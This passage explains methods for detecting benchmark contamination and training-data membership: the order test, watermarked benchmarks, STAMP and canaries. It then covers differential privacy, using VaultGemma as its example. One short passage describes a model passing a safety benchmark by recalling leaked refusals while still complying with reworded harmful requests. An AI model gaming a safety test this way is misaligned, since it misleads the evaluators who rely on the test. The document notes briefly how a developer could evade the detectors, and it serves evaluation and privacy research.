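To measure the effect of contamination, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, deliberately trained small models on test problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million weights, and their training data mixed web text with up to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. The gain came entirely from recall. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, no model got more than 0.04 percent right, even after training on hundreds of copies.

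A hundred copies of MATH made up about 2 percent of the largest model's training data, which is probably far more than an accidental leak would contribute. Scores on multiple-choice tests are easier to inflate, because the model only has to give the right option a higher probability than a few wrong ones. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion weights and found gains of about ten percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks after only eight exposures.

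Safety tests can leak into training data too. If a benchmark's dangerous requests leak along with the expected refusals, a model may pass by recalling those refusals and still comply when the same requests are reworded.

A single copy of MATH hardly changed the scores, but in almost all the models it lowered the loss on the test solutions, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to each token. The loss fell below the level that Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a model trained on clean data could reach with unlimited computing power. Their estimate extrapolates from five small model sizes, so the comparison is shaky, but it suggests that a good test could detect contamination before it distorts a score.

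### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for whether a model was trained on a benchmark, with a provable false positive rate. The test relies on the fact that many benchmarks list their questions in no particular order. If every order was equally likely to be the published one, the questions are exchangeable, and a model that was not trained on the benchmark should not systematically give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. A model trained on the published file may have learned, for example, that question 18 follows question 17, and so give the published order a higher probability. An auditor doesn't need the training data or the weights, only the probability that the model gives to any text the auditor chooses.

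The auditor joins the questions into one long text in their published order and records the probability the model assigns to it, then does the same for 99 random shuffles of the questions. Suppose that none of the shuffles is as likely as the original. If the model was not trained on the benchmark, the published order is one of 100 random orderings and has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. The p-value is therefore (0 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.01. If four shuffles had been at least as likely as the original, it would have been 0.05. The argument works for any model because it depends only on how the benchmark got its order.

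This simple version takes a lot of compute because each shuffle requires running the whole benchmark through the model again. Even with 99 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.01. For a low p-value, the model must also rate the published order as more likely than nearly all the shuffles, some of which may be likely for unrelated reasons, such as putting near-identical questions side by side.

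Oren and colleagues therefore also devised a version that cuts the list into consecutive blocks, or shards, for example 50 blocks of 20 questions. For each block, the auditor takes the logarithm of the probability of the original order and subtracts the average for shuffled versions of the same block. With a clean model, the 50 differences scatter around zero. If they average 2, with a standard deviation of 5, the average is 2/(5/√50) ≈ 2.8 standard errors above zero, and the p-value is about 0.3 percent. The published order now only has to be somewhat likelier than average in most blocks, rather than likelier than almost every shuffle. The theorem is a little weaker, because it assumes that the questions are independent draws from one source, and the false positive rate is exact only in the limit of many blocks.

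To find out how much contamination the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text in which they had planted ten test sets. Each set had between 500 and about 1,500 questions and appeared between one and 100 times. They shuffled each set first to guarantee exchangeability. The block version detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values of 2 in 100 billion or less. The simple version would have needed about 100 billion shuffles to reach p-values that low. Neither version detected any of the three sets that appeared only once. The researchers also trained a model on sets that appeared one to seven times, and in slides for a conference talk they reported a detection rate of around 50 percent for two to four copies.

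Oren and colleagues then tested four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions called ARC-Easy. They did not claim this as proof, because about 30 tests of models that had not been trained on the benchmarks would produce at least one p-value that low about 3 percent of the time.

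The test misses many kinds of leak. Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability* that it detects a copy of the benchmark file, so it misses questions that reached the training data as paraphrases, in another format or one at a time. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) add in *STAMP Your Content* that the model can only have learned the order of the questions if it processed long stretches of the benchmark together during training. Oren and colleagues designed the test for accidental leaks, and a developer who wants to cheat can defeat it by shuffling the questions before training. The false positive guarantee would still hold, but the test would have no power to detect the leak.

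Exchangeability can also fail. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) ran the order test on models that answer questions about medical images. Two of the 12 model-benchmark pairs gave p-values below 0.01. One was LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, but BLIP-2, an older model without medical training, gave a similarly low p-value on the same benchmark. Both signals disappeared when the researchers tested an arbitrary order of the questions instead of the published one. PathVQA groups questions about the same slide, which makes its published order more likely than a shuffle even for a model that has never seen it.

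The other low p-value was for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, a benchmark of questions about medical scans. It was 0.0005 with 10,000 shuffles and remained significant after a correction for 27 tests. BLIP-2 and another non-medical model showed no significant effect on SLAKE, so contamination is the better explanation. That conclusion depends on the comparison between models and not on the theorem alone, because nobody has shown that SLAKE's questions were in random order when its makers released it.

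### What a clean result is worth

A high p-value may mean that the model never saw the benchmark, or that the test was too weak to detect that it had. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) work out how to distinguish these cases for tests that average per-question scores.

Let *α* be the fraction of the benchmark's questions that leaked into the training data, and *m* the number of questions the auditor checks. Let *e* be the score's efficacy, the gap between the average scores of leaked and clean questions, in standard deviations. The leak shifts the overall average by *αe*, while chance shifts it by about 1/√*m*, so the ratio of the two shifts is *αe*√*m*. For a false positive rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent, this ratio has to be at least 2.486, so the smallest fraction that the auditor can reliably detect is about 2.486/(*e*√*m*).

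With an efficacy of 0.5 and 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable fraction is 2.486/(0.5 × 31.6), or about 16 percent. The audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting a leak of 160 questions, about a 47 percent chance for 100 questions, and about a 20 percent chance for 50. Halving the smallest detectable fraction takes four times as many questions, and a benchmark's makers may not have that many.

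A better score can increase a test's power only up to a limit. Let *ρ* be the highest efficacy any score could have, given the outputs the auditor can observe. Shihab and colleagues prove that no test of those outputs with a 5 percent false positive rate can have power above 0.05 + ½√((1 + *α*²*ρ*²)<sup>*m*</sup> − 1). If *ρ* is 0.5 and 2 percent of the questions leaked (*α* = 0.02), the most powerful possible test of 1,000 questions (*m* = 1,000) detects the leak at most 21 percent of the time. The proof assumes that the checked questions are independent and that the number of leaked questions does not change the pattern of outputs for either leaked or clean questions. It does not apply to an auditor who can search the training data.

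The formula for the smallest detectable fraction is an approximation, and it proved unreliable for small samples. Shihab and colleagues rearranged it to choose sample sizes for nine pairings of a model with a body of text, where they knew which items the model had trained on. Each test should have had 80 percent power, but the actual figures ranged from 1 to 74 percent. The traces in these experiments were strong, so the formula gave small sample sizes, between 8 and 42 items in one set of trials. The formula assumes a bell curve, which probably describes such small samples poorly. Simulating the actual test on items of known status worked better, giving sample sizes with 78.5 to 92 percent power in eight cases and no recommendation in the ninth.

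An outsider can seldom run that simulation on a commercial model, because it requires two comparable sets of questions, one that the model has trained on and one that it has not. The strength of the trace also depends on the form in which the questions leaked. In experiments on a small model with four copies of each item, exact copies left a standardised trace of 1.01, paraphrases 0.70 and copies with scrambled word order 0.44. When the model trained on the answers alone, Shihab and colleagues could not distinguish the result from ordinary further training. An auditor who calibrates a test on exact copies will therefore overestimate its power to detect a paraphrased leak.

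They also derived a guaranteed lower bound on the fraction of leaked questions. The bound is valid, but it was zero in all their experiments. Certifying a leak of 10 or 20 percent would have required between about 3,500 and 79,000 items in each comparison group.

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three published detection methods in 335 audits of 25 models whose training data was documented well enough to check the answers. The methods were right in 201 audits, or 60 percent, counting inconclusive results as failures.

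Dataset inference combines several weak signals to compare questions that a model may have trained on with questions it has never seen. It worked well on most samples from one large, uniform collection of text. But in a test by Zarzecki and colleagues, it wrongly reported that OLMo 2, a model with public training data, had trained on two benchmarks' training questions. They had used the same benchmarks' test questions for comparison, and the two sets may have differed in difficulty or style. A second method generates its own comparison text. With only 2,000 documents to learn from, it produced text so poor that a simple classifier could distinguish it from the real documents without consulting the model under audit. A third method, CoDeC, checks whether showing the model other examples from a dataset makes its predictions worse, which suggests that it has memorised the dataset. It gave similar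 scores to questions that the model had trained on and questions held back from the same source.

The count of correct audits can mislead. On OLMo 2, the method that generates its own comparison text got the most audits right (13 of 18) by raising only one alarm. It missed two of the three models that had trained on the benchmark in question.

### Why membership inference is not proof

Copyright holders often face a problem that looks simpler than the one benchmark makers face, because it involves one book or article and one model. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. The investigator typically measures the model's loss on the text and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it.

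Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one that removed watermarks) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish what test result would be unusual for a large commercial model that had not been trained on the text. The false positive rate is the chance that the test would still flag the model if the same developer had trained it in the same way without the text. An investigator would have to train such models to estimate this rate, but does not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and each attempt would cost about as much as the original. The method is sound and useful in a laboratory, where researchers train small models themselves.

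Investigators have tried to get around this by comparing the text with others that the model cannot have trained on, such as articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, so a model may assign them lower probability whether or not it trained on the older ones. Braun cites work in which a classifier could separate the two groups without using the model. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference, but the test then works only for articles from those few weeks. It may also have little power, since the developer may have copied the newspaper's site a year earlier.

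Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts can also produce false positives. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it had trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly indicate that it had trained on the books. Estimating the false positive rate correctly would require rewriting every web page the books had influenced and retraining the model.

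The same objection applies to evidence that may sound convincing in court. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

Access to a model's internals does not solve the problem. Braun trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing a text, to separate texts that might have been in the training data from texts that were not. The texts themselves also differed between the two groups, so Braun estimated a correction for that. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the correction. Braun found no significant result even for models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

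### Randomness planted before training

The false positive rate can be calculated if the owner of a text makes a random choice before publishing it. Zhang and colleagues describe how a news site could do this by hiding a random string, called a canary, in the code of a web page, where a crawler will collect it but readers will not see it.

Suppose the site draws its string at random from a list of 1,000 and keeps the list. Later it obtains the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and concludes that the model was trained on the published one if that string is among the ten with the lowest loss. The false positive rate is then at most 10/1,000, or 1 percent. The proof is the same as for the stolen bank card. Only ten strings can be in the top ten, however the model ranks them, and the site drew its string without regard to the model. The site doesn't need to know how the developer trained the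 model or what else was in the data.

The site must have drawn the string at random, and the string must not have influenced anything else in the training data. Few people will write about a random string, so the Harry Potter problem disappears. A judge must also believe that the site did not test the strings on the model first and then claim to have published the one that scored best. The theorem cannot prove this, but the site could deposit the list and the chosen string with a notary before publication. Rastogi and colleagues also object that planted strings interfere with the indexing and search that publishers depend on.

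Watermarks work on the same principle but use a random key instead of a random string. They spread a pattern through the wording, so they do not need a hidden passage.

Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction, in which the investigator gets the model to reproduce the text. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a passage has 50 tokens and the writer had two equally plausible choices for each, there are 2<sup>50</sup>, or about a million billion, possible passages. An investigator who tries 1,000 prompts has about a one in a trillion chance of getting the right passage from a model that never trained on it. Getting a model to continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" doesn't prove that it trained on a particular text, because there is only one plausible continuation.

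Extraction is the only one of these methods that works for texts already in circulation. The one-in-a-trillion figure is an estimate based on a simplified picture of writing, because writers don't draw their words at random from a list of known size. Extracting a long, distinctive passage is still strong evidence that the model was trained on it, though the model may have learned a newspaper's paragraph from another site that copied it. Extraction also succeeds only if the model has memorised the passage, so failure to extract a text does not show that the developer left it out.

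### Watermarked benchmarks

Sander and colleagues, most of them at Meta, applied the green-list watermark to benchmarks. Before release, the benchmark's makers have a language model reword each question, favouring tokens that a secret key marks as green. To test a suspect model, they run the questions through it and record the token it predicts as most likely at each position. A model that never trained on the questions should predict green tokens about half the time, because its predictions are unrelated to the key. A model that trained on them should predict green tokens more often. The test counts each combination of context and predicted token only once, to avoid the repetition problem that affects watermark detectors.

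Even a tiny bias can be detected with enough predictions. After 16 exposures to one benchmark, 53 percent of a model's roughly 47,000 predictions were green, about 1,400 more than half. The standard deviation of the green count is √(47,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 108, so the excess was 13 standard deviations, and the p-value was below 1 in 10<sup>38</sup>.

Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on 10 billion tokens, with different amounts of contamination. The table gives the increase in each model's score, in percentage points, and the p-value.

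| Exposures | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Subset of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain; p = 0.5 | no gain; p = 0.5 | no gain; p = 0.13 |
| 4 | 4.3 points; p = 0.001 | 3.1 points; p = 0.06 | 5.1 points; p = 2 in a million |
| 8 | 9.5 points; p = 3 in a million | 9.9 points; p = 3 in 100,000 | 10.2 points; p below 1 in a trillion |
| 16 | 18.2 points; p below 1 in a trillion | 24.9 points; p below 1 in a trillion | 23.5 points; p below 1 in a trillion |

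The test is more likely to detect contamination when the contamination has inflated the benchmark score more. Gains of around ten points or more always gave very strong evidence, and the test missed only one case, a gain of about three points on the smallest benchmark. This makes the test useful to an auditor who cares mainly about inflated scores. However, Sander and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated, which is essentially the misreading that Greenland and colleagues warn against.

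Rewording can damage a benchmark. Some questions, especially in mathematics, stopped making sense when a small model reworded them, and a larger model repaired only some of these. On ARC-Easy, though, several Llama models scored about the same on the original and reworded questions and kept the same ranking. A dishonest developer could evade detection by rewording the questions again, or by training the model to predict only the answers, so that it never learns to predict the watermarked words in the questions. Watermarking the answers might help, but many are too short.

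Rastogi and colleagues' method, STAMP, compares versions of the same text instead of counting green tokens. The publisher uses a language model to write several versions of each document, each watermarked with a different key, then releases one version at random and keeps the others private. For each document, an auditor compares the suspect model's loss on the released version with its average loss on the private ones. If the model never trained on the released versions, its loss should not be consistently lower on them. Because all versions of a document have the same meaning, other people's writing about the content should affect the model's loss on each version equally, which largely answers the Harry Potter objection.

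To test STAMP, Rastogi and colleagues took a model with a billion weights and trained it further on 6.7 billion tokens that included four benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001 percent of the text. STAMP detected all four, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007. Without the watermarks, the same comparison gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.02. The watermark makes the wording slightly unusual, and models tend to memorise unusual text more readily.

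STAMP also detected training on 500 research paper abstracts and 44 newsletter posts. When the researchers asked authors to judge 40 reworded abstracts, the authors accepted 24 as they were, preferred four to their own versions, and wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one.

A single copy was not enough for the order test, but the two experiments are not directly comparable. Oren and colleagues trained their model from scratch, whereas Rastogi and colleagues added the benchmarks to the further training of a pretrained model, so the traces may have been more recent. STAMP's guarantee also depends on how the publisher assigns the keys. If all the released documents share one key, a clean model might by chance assign higher probability to that key's wording throughout, and the comparison would wrongly indicate training. This problem does not seem to be large, since the lowest p-value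 was 0.07 in checks on clean models and on documents held back from training. The method also allows the publisher to draw a separate random key for each document, which would guard against the problem.

Every test here with a calculable false positive rate relies on a random choice that someone made before training. For exact exchangeability, Braun recommends dividing a pool of items at random and letting only one half into the training data, but this requires control over training. Outsiders control only what they publish, and they cannot add a watermark or a planted string to a benchmark or newspaper archive that developers have already copied. For those texts, they have to rely on extraction, on the developer's own records or on a court order to open the training data. For new benchmarks, Oren and colleagues recommend shuffling the questions at random before release and announcing the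 shuffle, which takes almost no effort.

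## What does differential privacy promise the people whose data a model is trained on?

Differential privacy mathematically limits how strong a trace training data can leave in a model. This serves a patient whose medical notes end up in the training data, but works against a publisher who wants to prove that a model trained on its articles. A developer that trains with differential privacy can prove an upper limit on the success of any membership inference test, which tries to tell whether particular data was used in training. The limit covers even tests not yet invented, and it depends on two numbers, epsilon and delta, and on what counts as one unit of data.

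### The definition

A simple survey illustrates the idea. A researcher asks people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs and tells each of them to toss a coin in private. They answer truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has taken drugs then answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't does so with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has taken drugs, but it doesn't prove that the person has. The researcher can still estimate how common drug use is, because the effect of the coins is predictable over many answers.

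For a language model, the output is a trained model instead of a "yes" or "no". Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one unit of data, let *A* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let *O* be any set of models that the procedure might produce. In the definition that McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *O*,

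Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *O*] + δ.

Adding or removing one unit of data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e<sup>ε</sup>, plus a small allowance δ. In the survey, δ is zero and e<sup>ε</sup> is 3, so ε is about 1.1. If ε were zero, no unit would make any difference, and the model would learn nothing.

Delta (a different quantity from the bonus in the green-list watermark) has to be tiny. A procedure that published each record outright with probability delta would satisfy the definition, and with a million records and a delta of one in a million, it would publish one record on average. In the usual training method, delta covers rare outcomes in which the factor rises above e<sup>ε</sup>, rather than outright publication of records.

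### Clip, add noise, keep accounts

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change the weights so that the model predicts that example better. The software averages the gradients and uses the result to adjust the weights. An unusual example, such as a page with someone's bank details, can have a very large gradient and so change the weights much more than a typical example does.

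DP-SGD first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length. If the maximum is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). No single example can then move the sum of the gradients by more than 1. Next, DP-SGD adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the sum, divides by the batch size and updates the weights. The noise has to be large enough to hide one example's contribution but small enough to preserve the direction that many examples share.

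Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights, shows the scale this takes. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) states that each training step used about 518,000 text sequences and that the noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping length. Across a billion weights, the noise has a total length of about 0.61 × √1,000,000,000, or 19,000 clipping lengths. If all 518,000 clipped gradients pointed the same way, their sum would be 27 times as long as the noise. With a batch of 1,000, the noise would be 19 times as long as the sum. The total noise also grows with the number of weights, which helps explain why the best private model for a given amount of computing is typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one, as McKenna and colleagues found.

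Each training step can reveal a little about the data, so the developer has to track the total privacy loss. The simplest rule is to add the epsilons, so ten steps at 0.2 each give a total of at most 2. Over VaultGemma's 100,000 steps, that rule would greatly overstate the loss. If a program publishes the same quantity 100 times with fresh noise each time, an observer who averages the results learns as much as from one publication with a tenth of the noise, not the hundredth that simple addition would imply. Choosing batches at random lowers the total further. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make up nearly 13 billion sequences, so any one sequence has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being used in a given step. A program called a privacy accountant combines these effects. *LLM-CEG* (2026), which applies DP-SGD to patient records, describes one that adds up the loss step by step and gets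 a tighter total than simple addition. The developer usually fixes epsilon and delta first, then uses the accountant to calculate how much noise to add.

### Why a cleverer attack does not help

Suppose an attacker writes a program that examines the finished model and answers "in" or "out" for a particular medical note. The models for which the program answers "in" form a set, and the definition of differential privacy covers every set of models. The probability of "in" when the note is in the training data is therefore at most e<sup>ε</sup> times the probability without it, plus δ. This bound holds however the program works, even if the attacker has the weights, has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the dataset. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that no computation on the output can weaken the guarantee,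 as long as it does not access the data again.

Few other protections for training data have this property. A developer that tries and fails to extract secrets from its own model has shown only that today's attacks fail. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which is critical of differential privacy for language, points out that attacks only improve with time.

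Training a model with differential privacy protects only the training data, not what people later type into the model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, an older model, after private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 2, 4 or 8. Across 1,500 prompts, an observer who saw the numbers in the model's sixth layer while it processed a new prompt could match them to the right prompt every time. A hospital that runs a model trained with differential privacy on somebody else's servers therefore needs another way to protect its queries.

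### What an epsilon of 2 means

With an epsilon of 2 and a delta of zero, examining the model can multiply an observer's odds that your record was in the training data by at most e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4. An observer who starts at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, can reach odds of at most 7.4 to 99, or about 7 percent. One who starts at 10 percent can reach at most about 45 percent, and one who starts at 50 percent can reach at most about 88 percent.

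The same limit applies to the tests that auditors and copyright holders run. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang et al., 2025) sets out the range of error rates that the definition allows. If we ignore delta, a test's power (its true positive rate) is at most e<sup>ε</sup> times its false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the power is at most 7.4 percent when epsilon is 2, and at most 55 percent when epsilon is 4. When epsilon is 8, the definition allows a power of more than 99.9 percent. A model with an epsilon of 8 may still leak very little in practice, but the theorem gives little reason to think so. Institutions have to decide who should choose epsilon.

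A low epsilon limits how much more anyone can learn about you from a model than from one trained on the same data without your record. They can still learn things about you from patterns in other people's records. If thousands of other patients' notes teach a model that a certain drug causes memory loss, someone who knows you take the drug can infer that your memory may be affected, whether or not your notes were in the data.

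### One sequence is not one person

VaultGemma's guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 in ten billion. Its privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is perhaps two pages of text. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together.

If a secret of yours appears in five sequences, removing it from the dataset means removing five units, and each removal can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e<sup>2</sup>. Together they can change it by a factor of up to e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000. The observer who began with a 1 percent suspicion could end up more than 99.5 percent sure. This is the worst case the theorem allows, not a forecast, but the theorem is the whole reason to use differential privacy instead of a less demanding precaution.

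Five is a plausible number. According to the *VaultGemma* report, Google sampled some documents up to seven times for the training mixture, though it sampled most sources fewer than three times, and repeated sequences count as separate units. For a page sampled seven times, the factor is e<sup>14</sup>, about 1.2 million, before counting any copies elsewhere on the web.

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but it can generally supply a fact that many sequences contain. This slightly overstates the protection, since the guarantee still allows one sequence to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 7.4. The model has to learn common facts, such as that Paris is in France, to be useful. But the training software treats a widely copied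 secret the same way as a widely known fact, so the model can learn the secret too.

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* that treating each text record as its own privacy unit gives weaker protection to people who contribute more records. Under the same epsilon, someone who has posted on a forum every day for ten years has far less protection than someone who posted once.

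### What privacy costs in ability

Before VaultGemma, the largest models trained with differential privacy had hundreds of millions of weights. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes VaultGemma as the first billion-weight model trained this way from scratch. No larger successor seems to have followed, though the leading models are vastly bigger. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining.

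Google compared it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, from 2019. Ramesh and colleagues added a test of factual accuracy. They gave each model the titles of 231 Wikipedia articles on science, all created after 2020, and had it write the articles. Another language model split what they wrote into single claims and checked each one against the real articles. The table shows the percentage of claims that were correct.

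| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google says private training now yields a model about as useful as an ordinary one from five years earlier. The result in the last row is harder to excuse, because VaultGemma only matched GPT-2 even though its training data probably included those articles, which didn't exist when GPT-2 came out.

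Differential privacy explains only part of the gap, because Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe. Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma, scored 50.3 on the science articles, but it has twice as many weights. Nobody has published a comparison in which privacy is the only difference.

Some loss of knowledge follows from the definition of differential privacy. A model would break the guarantee if it could reliably recite something that it had seen in only one sequence and could not otherwise have guessed, whether that was a patient's diagnosis or the melting point of an obscure compound. Ramesh and colleagues worry that private models make things up where they failed to learn, rather than simply leaving them out. The noise flattens the model's probabilities, which makes wrong words more likely.

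In return, VaultGemma seems to repeat very little of its training text. Google took about a million samples of that text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google found no matches, even when it allowed a tenth of the text to differ. Every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount.

Much more often, developers apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. This takes less computation and works with larger models. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with each 512-token sequence as the unit of privacy. On articles about recent AI products, 32.9 percent of the original model's claims were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7 percent, and private fine-tuning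 with an epsilon of 16 raised it to 33.8 percent. With a stricter epsilon of 8, the figure was 31.6 percent, so the model had learned nothing measurable about the new topics.

The automatic checker often disagreed with people, so five graduate students in computer science also judged claims from a sample of these articles. In the articles that the checker had rated well, the students found support in the source for 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of the claims from the private model, which was trained with an epsilon of 16. This suggests that the automatic scores understate the damage from private training.

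Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a made-up country, and varied how often each one appeared. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass, over 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with an epsilon of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts. Such a small dataset is an unusually hard case because it has few other examples to average out the noise. But hospitals and law firms that want to fine-tune on their own files are closer to this case than Google was.

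### Testing the claim from below

A proof gives an upper limit on leakage, but that limit holds only if the software clips every gradient, draws its batches at random and adds the right noise. To test this, auditors attack the model and calculate the smallest epsilon consistent with the attack's success. If that epsilon is higher than the proved one, the software or the proof contains a mistake.

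Panda and colleagues run such audits with canaries, which are test sequences planted in the training data. The auditor plants a random selection from 1,000 sequences and, after training, guesses that the ones with low loss were in the data. Suppose the auditor correctly identifies 20 percent of the planted sequences and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The ratio of these rates is 20, and its natural logarithm is 3.0. This would count against a developer's claim of an epsilon of 2, subject to an allowance for chance in a sample of this size.

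The result depends on choosing canaries that a model will memorise easily. Developers had mostly used random tokens, and Panda and colleagues argue that this led them to underestimate how much their models leak. Panda and colleagues instead end each canary with a token that is very rare in the training data, or with a new token that appears nowhere else. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model trained without differential privacy, these canaries raised the attack's power from 4.2 to 49.6 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

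Panda and colleagues then audited a privately fine-tuned model with a proven epsilon of 4 and found a lower bound of about 1. The true epsilon is somewhere in between, so the corresponding factor is between about 2.7 (e<sup>1</sup>) and 55 (e<sup>4</sup>). Part of the gap may be slack in the proof, which allows for an attacker who sees the model after every training step, while the auditor saw only the finished model's loss. Better canaries might also raise the lower bound. Panda and colleagues believe this was the first audit of language model training to find a lower bound above zero under such realistic limits on the attacker.

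An audit can disprove a developer's claim of differential privacy but can't prove it. Outsiders can run such an audit only if the developer let them add test examples, called canaries, to the data before training.

### Is privacy a property of records?

Brown and colleagues accept the theorem but object that it bounds the wrong thing. In their main example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob then mentions it to Charlie. If a developer removes everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages still contain her secret, and differential privacy protects her only about as well as that removal would.

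The emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, contain a real case. An employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She did not work at Enron and had written none of the emails, so she had no record of her own in the dataset for differential privacy to protect.

The guarantee also weakens as more people write about a secret, even when the secret, such as the identity of a source, remains just as sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for a year before they published anything. If each of 300 journalists counts as one unit with an epsilon of 2, the exponent in the bound for the group is 600, which is too large to provide any meaningful protection.

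Brown and colleagues base these cases on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view of privacy. In this view, whether it is acceptable to pass on information depends on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms on which the sender shared it. A counsellor may tell an ambulance crew, but not a neighbour, what a caller said. People can remember a secret and still keep it, because they judge whom to tell. Differential privacy instead limits what the model memorises, and it applies the same limit to a phone number on a business's website and one in a private message.

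Brown and colleagues want a guarantee for each secret instead of each record. To state it, someone would have to define where a secret begins and ends, but a secret, like help with a crime, has no exact definition. If Alice's divorce is private, for example, a message about who will get custody of her children may be private too. Differential privacy is provable partly because it doesn't require anyone to decide such cases.

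The second objection is that developers who fine-tune privately often start from a model pretrained without any protection on web text, which they treat as public. The *VaultGemma* report warns that this can create a false sense of security, because only the fine-tuning data is protected and the model may still reproduce text from its pretraining. Brown and colleagues go further and argue that text is not fair to use just because anyone can read it. The web includes leaked emails and posts written to expose someone's address. One developer put a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact details, and researchers later extracted them from GPT-2.

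Asking for permission would not fully solve this. Even experts only partly understand what a model might reveal, so an ordinary user can hardly judge the risk, and Bob cannot consent on Alice's behalf. The objection also applies to VaultGemma, which Google trained on the same web-based mixture as Gemma 2. A small epsilon limits what can happen to people as a result of the training, but it is not evidence that any of them agreed to the use of their data.

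### Larger units and narrower promises

Part of the first objection has a technical answer, which is to make the unit a whole person. User-level differential privacy compares a dataset that has everything you wrote with one that has none of it, so the factor stays at e<sup>ε</sup> whether you wrote five sequences or five thousand.

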